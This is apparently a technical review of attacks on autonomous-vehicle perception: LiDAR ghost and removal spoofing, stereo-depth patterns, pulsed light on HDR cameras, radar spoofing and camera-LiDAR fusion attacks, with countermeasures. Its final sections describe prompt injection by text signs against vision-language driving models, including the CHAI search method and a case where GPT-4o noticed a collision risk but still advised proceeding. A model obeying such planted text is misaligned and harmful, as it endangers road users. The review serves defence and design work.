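Manufacturers added two features to newer LiDARs to stop neighbouring sensors from interfering with each other. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse fires, so an attacker cannot predict the next one. Pulse fingerprinting marks the sensor's own light so that the sensor can recognise its echoes. For example, the sensor can send two pulses with a varying gap between them and reject echoes with a different gap.

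Sato and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and measured injection on seven of them. They could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. On the Hesai XT32, which has fingerprinting, at most 113 false points got through, about 2% of those attempted. An Ouster sensor with randomised timing let through only 28, but this is weak evidence that randomised timing works, because the number was low mainly for lack of a laser that matched the sensor's unusual wavelength.

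They then applied the measured errors to a ghost car in recorded driving data and ran five detectors on the result. The detectors detected the ghost car in 80% to 100% of cases without randomisation, but in only 16% to 34% on average with it, depending on the detector.

The training data mattered even more. One detector design accepted the ghost in 16% of cases when trained on Waymo's data, but in 100% when trained on nuScenes, another public dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the points did not stop it from detecting the ghost.

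These percentages need some caution because the simulation seems to have used distances that are twice too large. The Livox Horizon's firing interval varies by up to 150 nanoseconds either way. The distance formula divides by two because the light travels to the object and back, so this variation shifts a point by up to 22.5 metres, but the simulation used 45 metres. The figures for the other sensors also seem to omit the division by two.

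Removal attacks had to change too, because the earlier method required predicting the LiDAR's pulses. It moved an object's points so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discarded them as unreliable. Sato and colleagues instead flooded the receiver with pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR's own. Nearly every measurement then picks up a false pulse, and the object's points scatter to random distances. In an outdoor test, this hid five real cars from the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, for more than ten seconds.

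Fingerprinting at the XT32's level reduced the success of removal attacks by 63% on average, but of injection attacks by only 3%. About a hundred false points are enough to make a sensitive detector detect a car that isn't there, whereas a real car that loses a hundred points usually has enough left to be detected. A detector that needs more points would be harder to fool with false cars, but it would also make real cars easier to hide.

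### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

These experiments took place within about 10 metres of the sensor. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested attacks on a private test road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A roadside attack device automatically tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 metres away.

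They also developed an attack on fingerprinted sensors. If an attacker sends false pulses often enough, some will match the expected gap by chance, but a laser that fires that often overheats and weakens. The new attack therefore concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target. In stationary tests, it removed 96% to 100% of the points in a limited area on two fingerprinted sensors, whereas the earlier attack removed at most about 20%.

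The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian with and without an attack. The attack figures are for 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised timing (Livox Horizon): no attack | Under attack | Fingerprinting (Hesai AT128): no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
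| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On the sensor without fingerprinting, the attack worked almost perfectly down to 20 metres. The researchers give this as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, which requires hard braking at about 7 m/s². At the gentle 3 m/s² in the stop-sign example, the car would need 46 metres to stop.

The result for the fingerprinted sensor is less clear at short range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the 50% "success" shows no effect from the attack. At 40 metres and beyond, the effect is large and clear. The two sensors also used different detectors, so the table does not isolate the value of fingerprinting.

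A person drove the car in these runs, so Sato and colleagues also tested how driving software would respond by attacking a small automated vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the inflatable car at 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there while the attack lasted. The vehicle had an older LiDAR with a predictable scan, so the ghost-wall result does not apply to sensors with randomised timing. The researchers informed companies building Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and they note that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections.

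### Which LiDAR protections to choose

The measurements support choosing a LiDAR with both randomised timing and fingerprinting. These features protect localisation as well as object detection. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) injects points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, and it too requires a known scan pattern. *D-SLAMSpoof* recommends sensors with randomised pulses as a countermeasure.

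Stronger fingerprints have drawbacks, however. Sato and colleagues explain that more pulses per measurement require more laser power, which could endanger eyes, and that using power for authentication reduces the sensor's range. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* proposes a chip that chooses random parameters for every shot. The chip is designed for attackers who may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters, which is a sensible standard for a security feature.

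Adding more LiDARs may help less than it seems. Overlapping LiDARs interfere with each other, so probably only one scans each area, and a robotaxi with eight LiDARs may have no second laser measurement of a pedestrian. An attacker could also use several devices.

If the attack still succeeds, detecting it is easier than undoing it. Sato and colleagues argue that the scattered points form a distinctive pattern that software could recognise, and they suggest that the vehicle slow down in response. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) attempts to rebuild the scene. It uses the full waveform, a more detailed record of the received light, because false points statistically resemble genuine ones in the finished point cloud.

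In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) use mirrors to deceive a LiDAR without emitting any light. The mirror redirects the sensor's own pulse, so the returning light should have the correct timing and fingerprint, and checking either one can't be expected to reject it.

### Stereo cameras: distance from two views

A stereo camera measures distance without a laser, using two cameras side by side. Suppose the lenses are a distance *B* apart (the baseline) and have a focal length of *f* pixels. A point at depth *Z* and sideways position *X* appears at *fX*/*Z* in the left image and at *f*(*X* − *B*)/*Z* in the right one. The difference between these positions is the disparity, *d* = *fB*/*Z*, so

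$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 0.12 metres, *fB* is 84, so a disparity of 4.2 pixels corresponds to a distance of 20 metres and 2.1 pixels to 40 metres. Small matching errors cause larger distance errors at long range. If the software underestimates the disparity by one pixel, an object at 20 metres appears to be at 26 metres, and an object at 40 metres appears to be at 76.

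Stereo depth estimation relies on software finding the same point in both images. *DoubleStar* (2021) defeated this matching by aiming a separate light at each lens. The software treated the two lights as one object and reported an obstacle close to the camera.

Repeating patterns are an even simpler way to mislead stereo matching. The stripes look much alike, so if the pattern repeats every 3 pixels, disparities of 1.2, 4.2 and 7.2 pixels can fit almost equally well. For an object at 20 metres, the software then has to choose between distances of 70, 20 and 12 metres.

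Repeating a pattern is not always enough to deceive a stereo camera. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plainly repeated patch at 7 metres was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. However, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns gave them fine control over the estimated depth. They attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images. The results may therefore differ because of how the pattern falls on the pixel grid.

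The researchers tested the attack on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. The researchers also demonstrated the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA simulator.

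The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test from the same study. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared closer than it was. Even a small pattern can cause this error. Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regular structures can also cause it without an attacker. The weakness therefore belongs in the SOTIF analysis as well as the TARA.

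Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose detecting and suppressing false depths using similarity scores, which measure how well each candidate match fits. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and avoids the wrong match. For neural networks, the team modified the models. They tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors.

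A third camera could also make accidental confusion less likely. If it provided a second baseline of 0.20 metres, the new pair's nearest candidates for the same object and pattern would be 35, 20 and 14 metres, and only 20 would appear on both lists. A team would still have to test this setup against patterns designed for both baselines.

### Cameras: an image built from several exposures

A camera pixel collects light for a set time. Too long an exposure washes out the sky and too short an exposure leaves the shadows black, so many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. In one commercial sensor, the exposures last about 0.8, 6 and 50 milliseconds.

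Merging exposures into one image relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FLASH that uses pulsed light to break this assumption. The pulses reach some exposures more than others, and the merged image can come out darker even though the attacker has added light. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but no access to it.

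In an indoor test at 2 metres, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under continuous light of matching intensity, as were about a third of the frames from a Wyze security camera. Other cameras brightened or lost contrast in part of the image. HDR does not explain all of the effect, because a camera that was not using it also lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames, though the loss rarely reached 80%.

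The automotive test used the comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device running the OpenPilot software. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. Without the attack, OpenPilot's screen showed a red path when there was an obstacle. During the attack, it showed neither this red path nor the green path for an open road. But the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The researchers did not observe whether detection or vehicle control failed.

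In simulation, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at close range. So far, the attack is better evidence of a weakness in HDR cameras than of a danger to a car at speed.

A buyer can reduce this risk by choosing a camera that captures the bright and dark parts of the scene at the same time, for example with split pixels. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to transfer directly to such designs. For cameras that take exposures in sequence, they propose discarding any exposure that does not fit the others. Their prototype caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. But the test corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the unoptimised software added 109 milliseconds per image, which is more than the 100 milliseconds between images from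 a camera that delivers ten a second.

An attacker who can touch the vehicle has the simpler option of sticking a specific tape over the camera or LiDAR. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes this perspective-shift attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. With the tape in place, light no longer reaches the sensor along the path the manufacturer calibrated. Laskov reports no measured displacement or driving test. Robotaxi operators could reasonably inspect the sensors at the depot and check their alignment against known objects, especially after a vehicle has stood unattended.

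### Radar: distance from a change in frequency

Most automotive radars send out a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further. The receiver measures the difference *f*ᵦ, and if the frequency rises at a rate *S*, the distance to a stationary object is

$$R = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}$$

If a radar's frequency rises by 30 MHz every microsecond, an echo from an object 30 metres away returns 200 nanoseconds after transmission, and its frequency differs by 6 MHz from the signal then being sent. The radar measures speed from changes in the echo between one chirp and the next, and direction from differences between several antennas.

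Radar's distance calculation, like LiDAR's, is correct only if the signal received is the sensor's own echo. An attacker can send an imitation echo with a different delay, which creates a false target or makes a real one appear at the wrong distance. A strong signal can also saturate the receiver and hide real targets. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, adds that tags made of specially structured material can create or hide targets without transmitting anything.

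The review also notes that these attacks are difficult because the signal weakens with distance, hiding a target requires enough power to saturate the radar, and falsifying a target's direction requires precise control of the angle. To move a target convincingly, the attacker also has to keep sending a consistent sequence of signals.

Researchers have nonetheless advanced from jamming radar to deceiving it more precisely. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a low-cost device that falsified distance readings and a later system that falsified distance and speed together. The survey also covers other work with five attack scenarios, including emergency braking and lane changes. It is less clear how well such attacks work from the roadside against a car at 60 km/h, so a team should not assume that the LiDAR results apply to radar.

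Radars can also interfere with each other without any attacker. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) explains that automotive radars share their frequency band with little coordination, and that interference can corrupt chirps or produce false targets. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) found a high risk of malfunction in dense simulated traffic where every vehicle carries radar.

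Bazzi and colleagues studied three ways to reduce radar interference. Two switch the radar to a random frequency, either for each measurement frame or for every chirp, and the third uses the vehicle's compass direction to reduce interference from oncoming traffic. Random switching should also make a radar harder to imitate, for the same reason that randomised timing protects a LiDAR, but the study concerns only accidental interference. A jammer that covers the whole band would also not need to predict the next frequency.

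### Comparing the options

| Attack | Proximity needed | Evidence on moving vehicles | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR ghost object | Roadside, in view of the sensor | About 1,000 points injected at 60 km/h; automated vehicle stopped from 15 km/h; both with an older sensor | Randomised timing |
| LiDAR object removal | Roadside, up to 110 m from the vehicle | Pedestrian hidden at 60 km/h; automated vehicle hit a mock car at 5 km/h | Fingerprinting, though a newer attack can bypass it; slowing down when points scatter |
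| False stereo depth | Pattern on an object in view, printed or projected | Emergency braking in a real driving setting; up to 40 km/h in simulation | Similarity scores, tested in simulation and on a real vehicle |
| Pulsed light on HDR camera | A few metres, mainly in low light | None; the test car was parked | Simultaneous exposures; rejecting inconsistent exposures |
| Tape on camera or LiDAR | Physical contact | None reported by Laskov | Inspection and alignment checks |
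| Radar false or hidden target | Within range of the attacker's signal | Unclear at road speed | Random frequency changes, designed against interference |

For the driverless taxi, LiDAR removal attacks deserve the most attention because the attacker can stay at the roadside and the tests reached normal city speeds. Cameras and radar may still detect the pedestrian, but that depends on how the vehicle combines its sensor data.

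Data sheets do not provide enough information to judge how hard a LiDAR is to deceive. Sato and colleagues had to measure the firing intervals themselves, and manufacturers have not published how their fingerprinting works. A buyer should therefore ask how much the timing varies, how closely an echo has to match the fingerprint, and whether a firmware update can change either. The answers need to cover the exact model and firmware that will go into the vehicle, because two LiDARs labelled "anti-interference" can differ greatly in how many false points they let through.

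## Combining sensors and deciding how the vehicle acts on them

A false LiDAR reading does harm only if it changes how the vehicle moves. The reading first passes through sensor fusion and the tracker. A prediction module then estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and the planner chooses a path around them. Any of these stages can filter out an error or make it worse.

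### Where the sensors' data meet

*SoK*, a review of 48 attack studies by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), describes two main designs for combining sensors. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed measurements before a network looks for objects in them, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image. The network can then learn from both sensors at once, but this requires a lot of computing power and precise calibration. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results. Many designs fall in between and merge features that networks have computed from each sensor's data.

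Late fusion needs a rule for deciding when two detections belong to the same object. A common rule projects the LiDAR's 3D box *b*_L onto the image and measures how far it overlaps with the camera's box *b*_C:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cap b_C)}{\text{area}(\text{Proj}(b_L)\cup b_C)} > \tau$$

The score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If it exceeds the threshold *τ*, the system treats the two detections as one object.

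### Following an error to the brakes

In another review titled *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace errors through the whole vehicle with a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the system and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition. For example, a LiDAR error leads to an error in the merged object list only if the LiDAR dominates the fusion.

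Each node also has ratings for properties such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, how far from the vehicle it appears, and its continuity, which is how reliably it recurs from frame to frame (a frame is one image or scan). If an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is at most medium, but tracking can raise that to high by bridging the frames in which the attack fails.

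Zhang and colleagues apply the graph to a LiDAR attack that creates a ghost car. On the direct route, the detector reports a car just ahead and the planner brakes hard. This works only if the ghost appears very close, and they consider it difficult to create one within 5 metres against modern LiDARs and robust detectors.

A ghost, meaning a detected car that does not exist, can also cause hard braking when it starts farther away. Because the ghost moves, the tracker gives it a history and a speed, and the prediction module predicts that its path will cross the vehicle's. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

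Suppose an attacker makes a ghost car appear 20 metres ahead of the driverless taxi and 3 metres to the side of its path, moving towards the path at 2 m/s. The prediction module calculates that it will be in the taxi's way after 1.5 seconds, by which time a taxi at 50 km/h will have covered 21 metres. To stop within 20 metres, the taxi has to brake at about 5 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for gentle braking, so the attacker has caused hard braking without faking a car at close range.

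However, the ghost must persist over many frames and move plausibly. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it much harder to sustain a prediction error over six frames than to cause one in a single frame. Baidu's Apollo, a real driving system, also smooths each object's path before predicting its movement and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly, so an attack that works on a chain of research models may fail on Apollo.

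Tracking and prediction can also fail when the detector locates an object correctly but labels it wrongly. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, dropped the old one for the car. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car had no predicted path. In another demonstration, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's estimate of its own position led it to predict that another car would accelerate towards it. The researchers inserted these errors into the data, so the demonstrations show how errors can spread but not how easily an attacker could cause them.

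Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of attacks they knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six measures. Only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. A team can use the graphs to find where a defence would interrupt the attack, but not to calculate how often an attack would succeed, because they contain no probabilities.

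### How much a second sensor helps

The usual argument for fusion is that two sensors rarely fail together. If a camera and a LiDAR each independently miss 5% of obstacles, both miss 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05).

Bad weather is enough to break the independence. Suppose the taxi spends 5% of its time in fog, and each sensor misses 43% of obstacles in fog and 3% in clear air. Each still misses 5% on average. But the rate at which both miss is now

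0.95 × 0.03² + 0.05 × 0.43² = 1.0%,

four times the earlier figure, and more than nine-tenths of these double misses happen in fog. The sensors' errors are still independent within each kind of weather in this example. A team that multiplies two average miss rates will therefore underestimate the danger, and should measure double misses directly in each condition of the ODD.

An attack on both sensors raises the double-miss rate far more. Someone could put an object on the road that both sensors miss together 90% of the time, even if they rarely fail together in normal traffic.

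The 0.25% miss rate also applies only if the vehicle reacts when either sensor detects something, so it reacts to either sensor's false alarms as well. The table assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false obstacle in 1% of frames.

| Rule for accepting an obstacle | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted | Sensors to deceive to hide an obstacle | Sensors to deceive to create one |
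|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 5% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

At ten frames a second, accepting either sensor's detections produces about 716 false obstacles an hour, compared with 360 for one sensor. If the vehicle waits until an obstacle has appeared in three frames in a row, the rate falls to about one every three and a half hours. This delays its response by 0.2 seconds, in which it travels about 3 metres at 50 km/h. The reduction is smaller in practice, because a shiny surface that causes a false alarm in the first frame will probably cause another in the next.

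With two sensors, a rule that makes real obstacles harder to hide also makes false ones easier to create. A third sensor, such as radar, reduces this tradeoff, but only if it can detect the same objects and does not share the others' weaknesses. Real fusion software weighs confidence scores and positions instead of counting votes, so a team has to test which sensor prevails when they disagree.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that only four had been tested against sensor fusion.

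### An object that camera and LiDAR both miss

A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects LiDAR measurements, and a laser aimed at a LiDAR hides nothing from the camera. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose shape as a single cause that would affect both sensors. A dent in a traffic cone moves LiDAR points and changes the pixels in the camera image.

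The attackers had white-box access to both detectors. A program altered the cone's surface step by step to reduce both detectors' confidence at once, while limiting how far each part of the surface could move. An attack counted as successful only if neither detector found the object, so no rule for merging their results could have recovered it.

In tests that inserted a cone, a bench and a toy car into 100 recorded scenes, the attack succeeded in at least 91% of cases for every combination of object and detector pair. It shifted the objects' surfaces by only about 3.4 cm on average. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in 8% of scenes, so the shape mattered far more than the amount of deformation. Objects designed for one pair of detectors also worked against other pairs in about 75% of cases.

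The physical tests were more limited. On a real road, a vehicle's LiDAR detector found an altered 75 cm cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary box in 84 of 99. This test did not include a camera. The test with both sensors used a miniature road and a small printed cone, which both detectors missed at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none.

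These results refute the assumption that at least one sensor will always detect the obstacle. They do not give a success rate for vehicles on the road, because the team never tested a full-size object against both sensors. The detectors also date from 2021 or earlier, and Apollo and Autoware.AI used hand-written rules for fusion, so the attack's effect on fusion by a neural network remained unknown.

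Existing defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect, and retraining one camera model with altered objects cut it to 69%. A light form of adversarial training left it at 95%. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or sensors with different viewpoints, but they tested neither and note that an object's shape also affects radar.

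### A LiDAR attack that agrees with the camera

An attacker may not need to deceive the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested ordinary ghost cars, which appear where the camera shows only empty road. Three of four fusion models generally accepted fewer than 5% of them. The fourth was much more vulnerable, apparently because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

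The frustum attack avoids disagreement between the camera and LiDAR by using a real car. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so a box around the car in the image is consistent with an object anywhere inside the frustum, the pyramid that extends from the camera through the box. If the attacker adds false LiDAR points inside the frustum, the camera's detection appears to support them.

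This works because of how late fusion matches detections. Suppose a real car is 25 metres away and a ghost of the same size appears 7 metres behind it, in the same line of sight. In the image, the ghost's box lies inside the real car's box and is 25/32 = 78% as wide and as high. It therefore covers 61% of the real box's area, which gives an overlap score of 0.61. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would match the camera's detection of the real car to the ghost.

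Hallyburton and colleagues give an example from a model that uses the camera's bounding box to select LiDAR points. The real car was 25 metres away and had 238 LiDAR points on it, but 20 false points led the model to place the car at their position, 7 metres farther away.

They simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, some using LiDAR alone and others fusion. Nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away was "attackable", meaning that at least one tested combination of distance and number of points created a false car. This is not a success rate, because an attacker on the road cannot try every combination and keep the best. At 35 metres, the attack could also make six of the seven detectors miss about half of the real cars.

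The false points did not need to form the outline of a car, and fewer than 20 were usually enough. This is worrying because even the fingerprinted LiDAR in Sato and colleagues' tests let through up to 113 false points. However, randomised timing scatters points over many metres, which should make it hard to keep them together. Hallyburton and colleagues used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan and a stationary victim vehicle for their physical demonstration, so their results do not show how well the attack works on newer sensors in traffic.

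### Bird's-eye-view models and late data

Many newer fusion models convert camera and LiDAR features into a shared bird's-eye-view map and detect objects on it. This avoids having to match bounding boxes from separate detectors, but the features must line up in space and time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched sensor timing by delaying the LiDAR data by one second before giving it to BEVFusion, a widely used sensor-fusion model. Objects appeared in the wrong places and some disappeared, including a vehicle 10 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, the taxi moves 14 metres in that second, so the delayed scan shows its surroundings from 14 metres back.

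Earlier tests of misaligned sensors usually used delays of less than half a second. Some published attacks slow a detector by giving it too much to process, and Zhang and colleagues report delays of more than eight seconds in some cases. Slowing a detector would take an attacker much less precision than hiding a particular car. But the researchers created the delay in recorded data and showed one example, so their test shows a weakness in the model, not a complete attack.

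A team can guard against timing mismatches between sensors by recording when each measurement was taken and not merging those taken too far apart. The vehicle then has to drive on the remaining sensor for a while, so the team should test driving this way as a normal operating mode.

### Checking whether the measurements agree

Consistency checks look for measurements that cannot all be correct. A spatial check compares the positions that different sensors report, and a temporal check compares successive frames. A physical check tests whether the scene obeys physical rules, for example that a solid car stops laser beams from reaching anything behind it.

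A simple temporal check would reject a car that appears 40 metres away in one frame and 33 metres away a tenth of a second later, because it would have to be approaching at 70 m/s. This would catch many crude ghosts, but an attacker who knows about the check can move the ghost 1.5 metres closer per frame, an ordinary closing speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). One camera attack in Zhang and colleagues' review switches a projected image on and off in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

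Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt CARLO, the LiDAR check based on blocked beams, and confirmed that it greatly reduced the success of ghost cars just in front of the vehicle. But at 30 metres, ghosts succeeded almost as often as they did without the check. A distant car covers a smaller angle, so fewer beams pass through the space a real car would block, which gives the check less evidence. An attacker could therefore start a ghost far away and move it closer, giving the tracker many frames to accept it before the check becomes effective.

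CARLO can also make the vehicle less safe. If false points appear behind a real car, the laser seems to have passed through it, and CARLO rejects the car as fake. In simulation, up to 200 false points removed real cars 50 metres away in more than 40% of cases. The attacker did not need to arrange the points in a particular pattern.

ShadowCatcher, which examines the "shadow" an object leaves in the LiDAR scan, also performed worse than its developers had reported. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this partly to the original evaluation, which tuned the method on its own test data and gave it the true positions of objects. LIFE, which compares camera and LiDAR data directly, works well against ordinary ghosts according to its published results, but the frustum attack avoids the contradictions LIFE checks for.

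Khan and colleagues list defences that check whether sensors agree as a gap in the research. The results so far suggest that developers should test new defences of this kind against attackers who know how they work, and count how many real objects the checks remove as well as how many ghost objects they catch.

### Responding to a doubtful obstacle

CARLO's failure with real cars stems partly from what the system does after the check. Fusion can pass a doubtful object to the planner with a record of which sensors detected it and which should have but did not, rather than deleting the object or treating it as certain.

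The planner can then respond in stages. If only the LiDAR reports an obstacle 60 metres ahead, the taxi could slow from 50 to 40 km/h while it waits for the camera or radar to confirm it. With braking at 5 m/s², this shortens its stopping distance from about 19 metres to 12. If there is no obstacle, passengers lose a few seconds and a driver behind has time to react. If the reported obstacle is close, the taxi has to brake for a single sensor's detection, because waiting could kill someone.

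This approach still lets an attacker slow traffic, and it cannot help with an object that every sensor misses. For hidden objects, the team can have the planner detect places where a sensor should register the road surface but gets no usable data, and limit the speed to what the visible distance allows.

A map can help in the same way with the taxi's stop sign. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, an altered sign leads to a traffic violation only if the vehicle has no map data to correct the camera. If the map and the camera disagree, stopping is usually safer, but the map will not include a temporary sign put up this morning.

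### Text commands in the scene

The graph assumes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues leave out vehicles driven by large general-purpose models, including vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers hope such models can use general knowledge to handle situations too rare to appear in the training data, such as a worker waving traffic around a fallen tree.

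DriveLM gives a model images from six cameras and asks it in turn what is present, what will happen next and what the vehicle should do. The final answer is an action such as "brake". Because the model can read, any text in view of the cameras might influence that answer.

*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) tested this weakness outside driving. Instructions drawn onto an image made OpenAI's GPT-4V switch from its task to the attacker's in 15.8% of cases. Models better at reading text and following instructions were easier to redirect, so improving a model's general ability could increase the risk.

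Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a method for finding signs that change a vehicle's or drone's decision. The attacker can query the model and knows the instructions its developers gave it, but does not know its internals. The goal is one sign that works in many images of a scene:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi))=y_i\big]$$

Here *f* is the model, *p* is its text instructions, and *I*ᵢ is one of *n* images. The function *g* adds a sign with wording and appearance *π* to the image, and *y*ᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the attack succeeds.

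There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, a language model generates short phrases, then uses feedback on how well each one worked to generate more, which produces a small dictionary. The second stage looks for the best combination of phrase and colours by trying random combinations, keeping the most successful and drawing the next round mainly from similar ones.

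The wording usually mattered more than the colours, but both contributed. In DriveLM tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, optimised signs succeeded against GPT-4o 84% of the time. Phrases from the dictionary in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, and a randomly chosen phrase with optimised colours 58%.

Burbano and colleagues ran the DriveLM tests on nuScenes images with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5 8B. With GPT-4o, the signs succeeded in 81.8% of the images used in the search and 81.9% of new ones. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer with and without a sign, both on new images and in photographs from a small robotic vehicle.

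| Test | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: with sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL's 51% on DriveLM overstates the effect of the sign, because the model gave the dangerous answer in a third of cases without it. The sign accounts for almost all of GPT-4o's result. In one small-vehicle test, GPT-4o's answer mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended proceeding because the sign seemed to indicate that it was safe.

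The only closed-loop simulation involved a drone that had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. The small-vehicle figures are based on the model's answers to photographs taken from the vehicle's camera while another robot blocked its way, not on collisions.

These experiments do not show that cars on sale will obey such signs. The researchers used DriveLM's questions with general-purpose models and did not test a manufacturer's driving system. A production car may have a separate object detector, other sensors and an emergency brake that would override a command to drive into a pedestrian. Burbano and colleagues defend their choice of models by noting that these can be deployed in commercial vehicles, but a car can run a language model without letting it control the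 brakes. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones could be more resistant, or less resistant if they read and follow text better.

### How much authority a language model should have

Blocking all text in the scene would stop this attack, but it would also make the model ignore temporary signs and a handwritten board held by a worker directing traffic. Requiring proof of identity does not work well on a public street either, because the taxi cannot know in advance who may have to give it instructions. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

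If the same model reads the sign and makes that judgment, the sign can influence both. In the GPT-4o example, the model identified the danger and then discounted it. It is safer to limit what the model can make the vehicle do and to have a separate part of the system check for collisions.

| Authority of the model | What a false text command could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the scene to remote staff | Mislead a person, who can check the images | Slow help in unusual situations |
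| Can ask the planner for more caution | Slow or stop the vehicle without need | Anyone with a sign can obstruct traffic |
| Can propose a manoeuvre that a separate module checks | Cause a wrong turn or detour that passes the checks | The checks need reliable perception of their own |
| Chooses the action directly | Send the vehicle into a crossing full of people | No independent protection |

For a driverless taxi, the third level is probably the most a team could justify on current evidence, and the second is a sensible starting point. The model could suggest that the taxi follow a worker's directions into the opposite lane. The planner would then use LiDAR and radar to confirm that the lane is clear, keep the speed low and perhaps request approval from remote staff. A sign could still send the taxi down the wrong street, but it could not remove a pedestrian from the object list.

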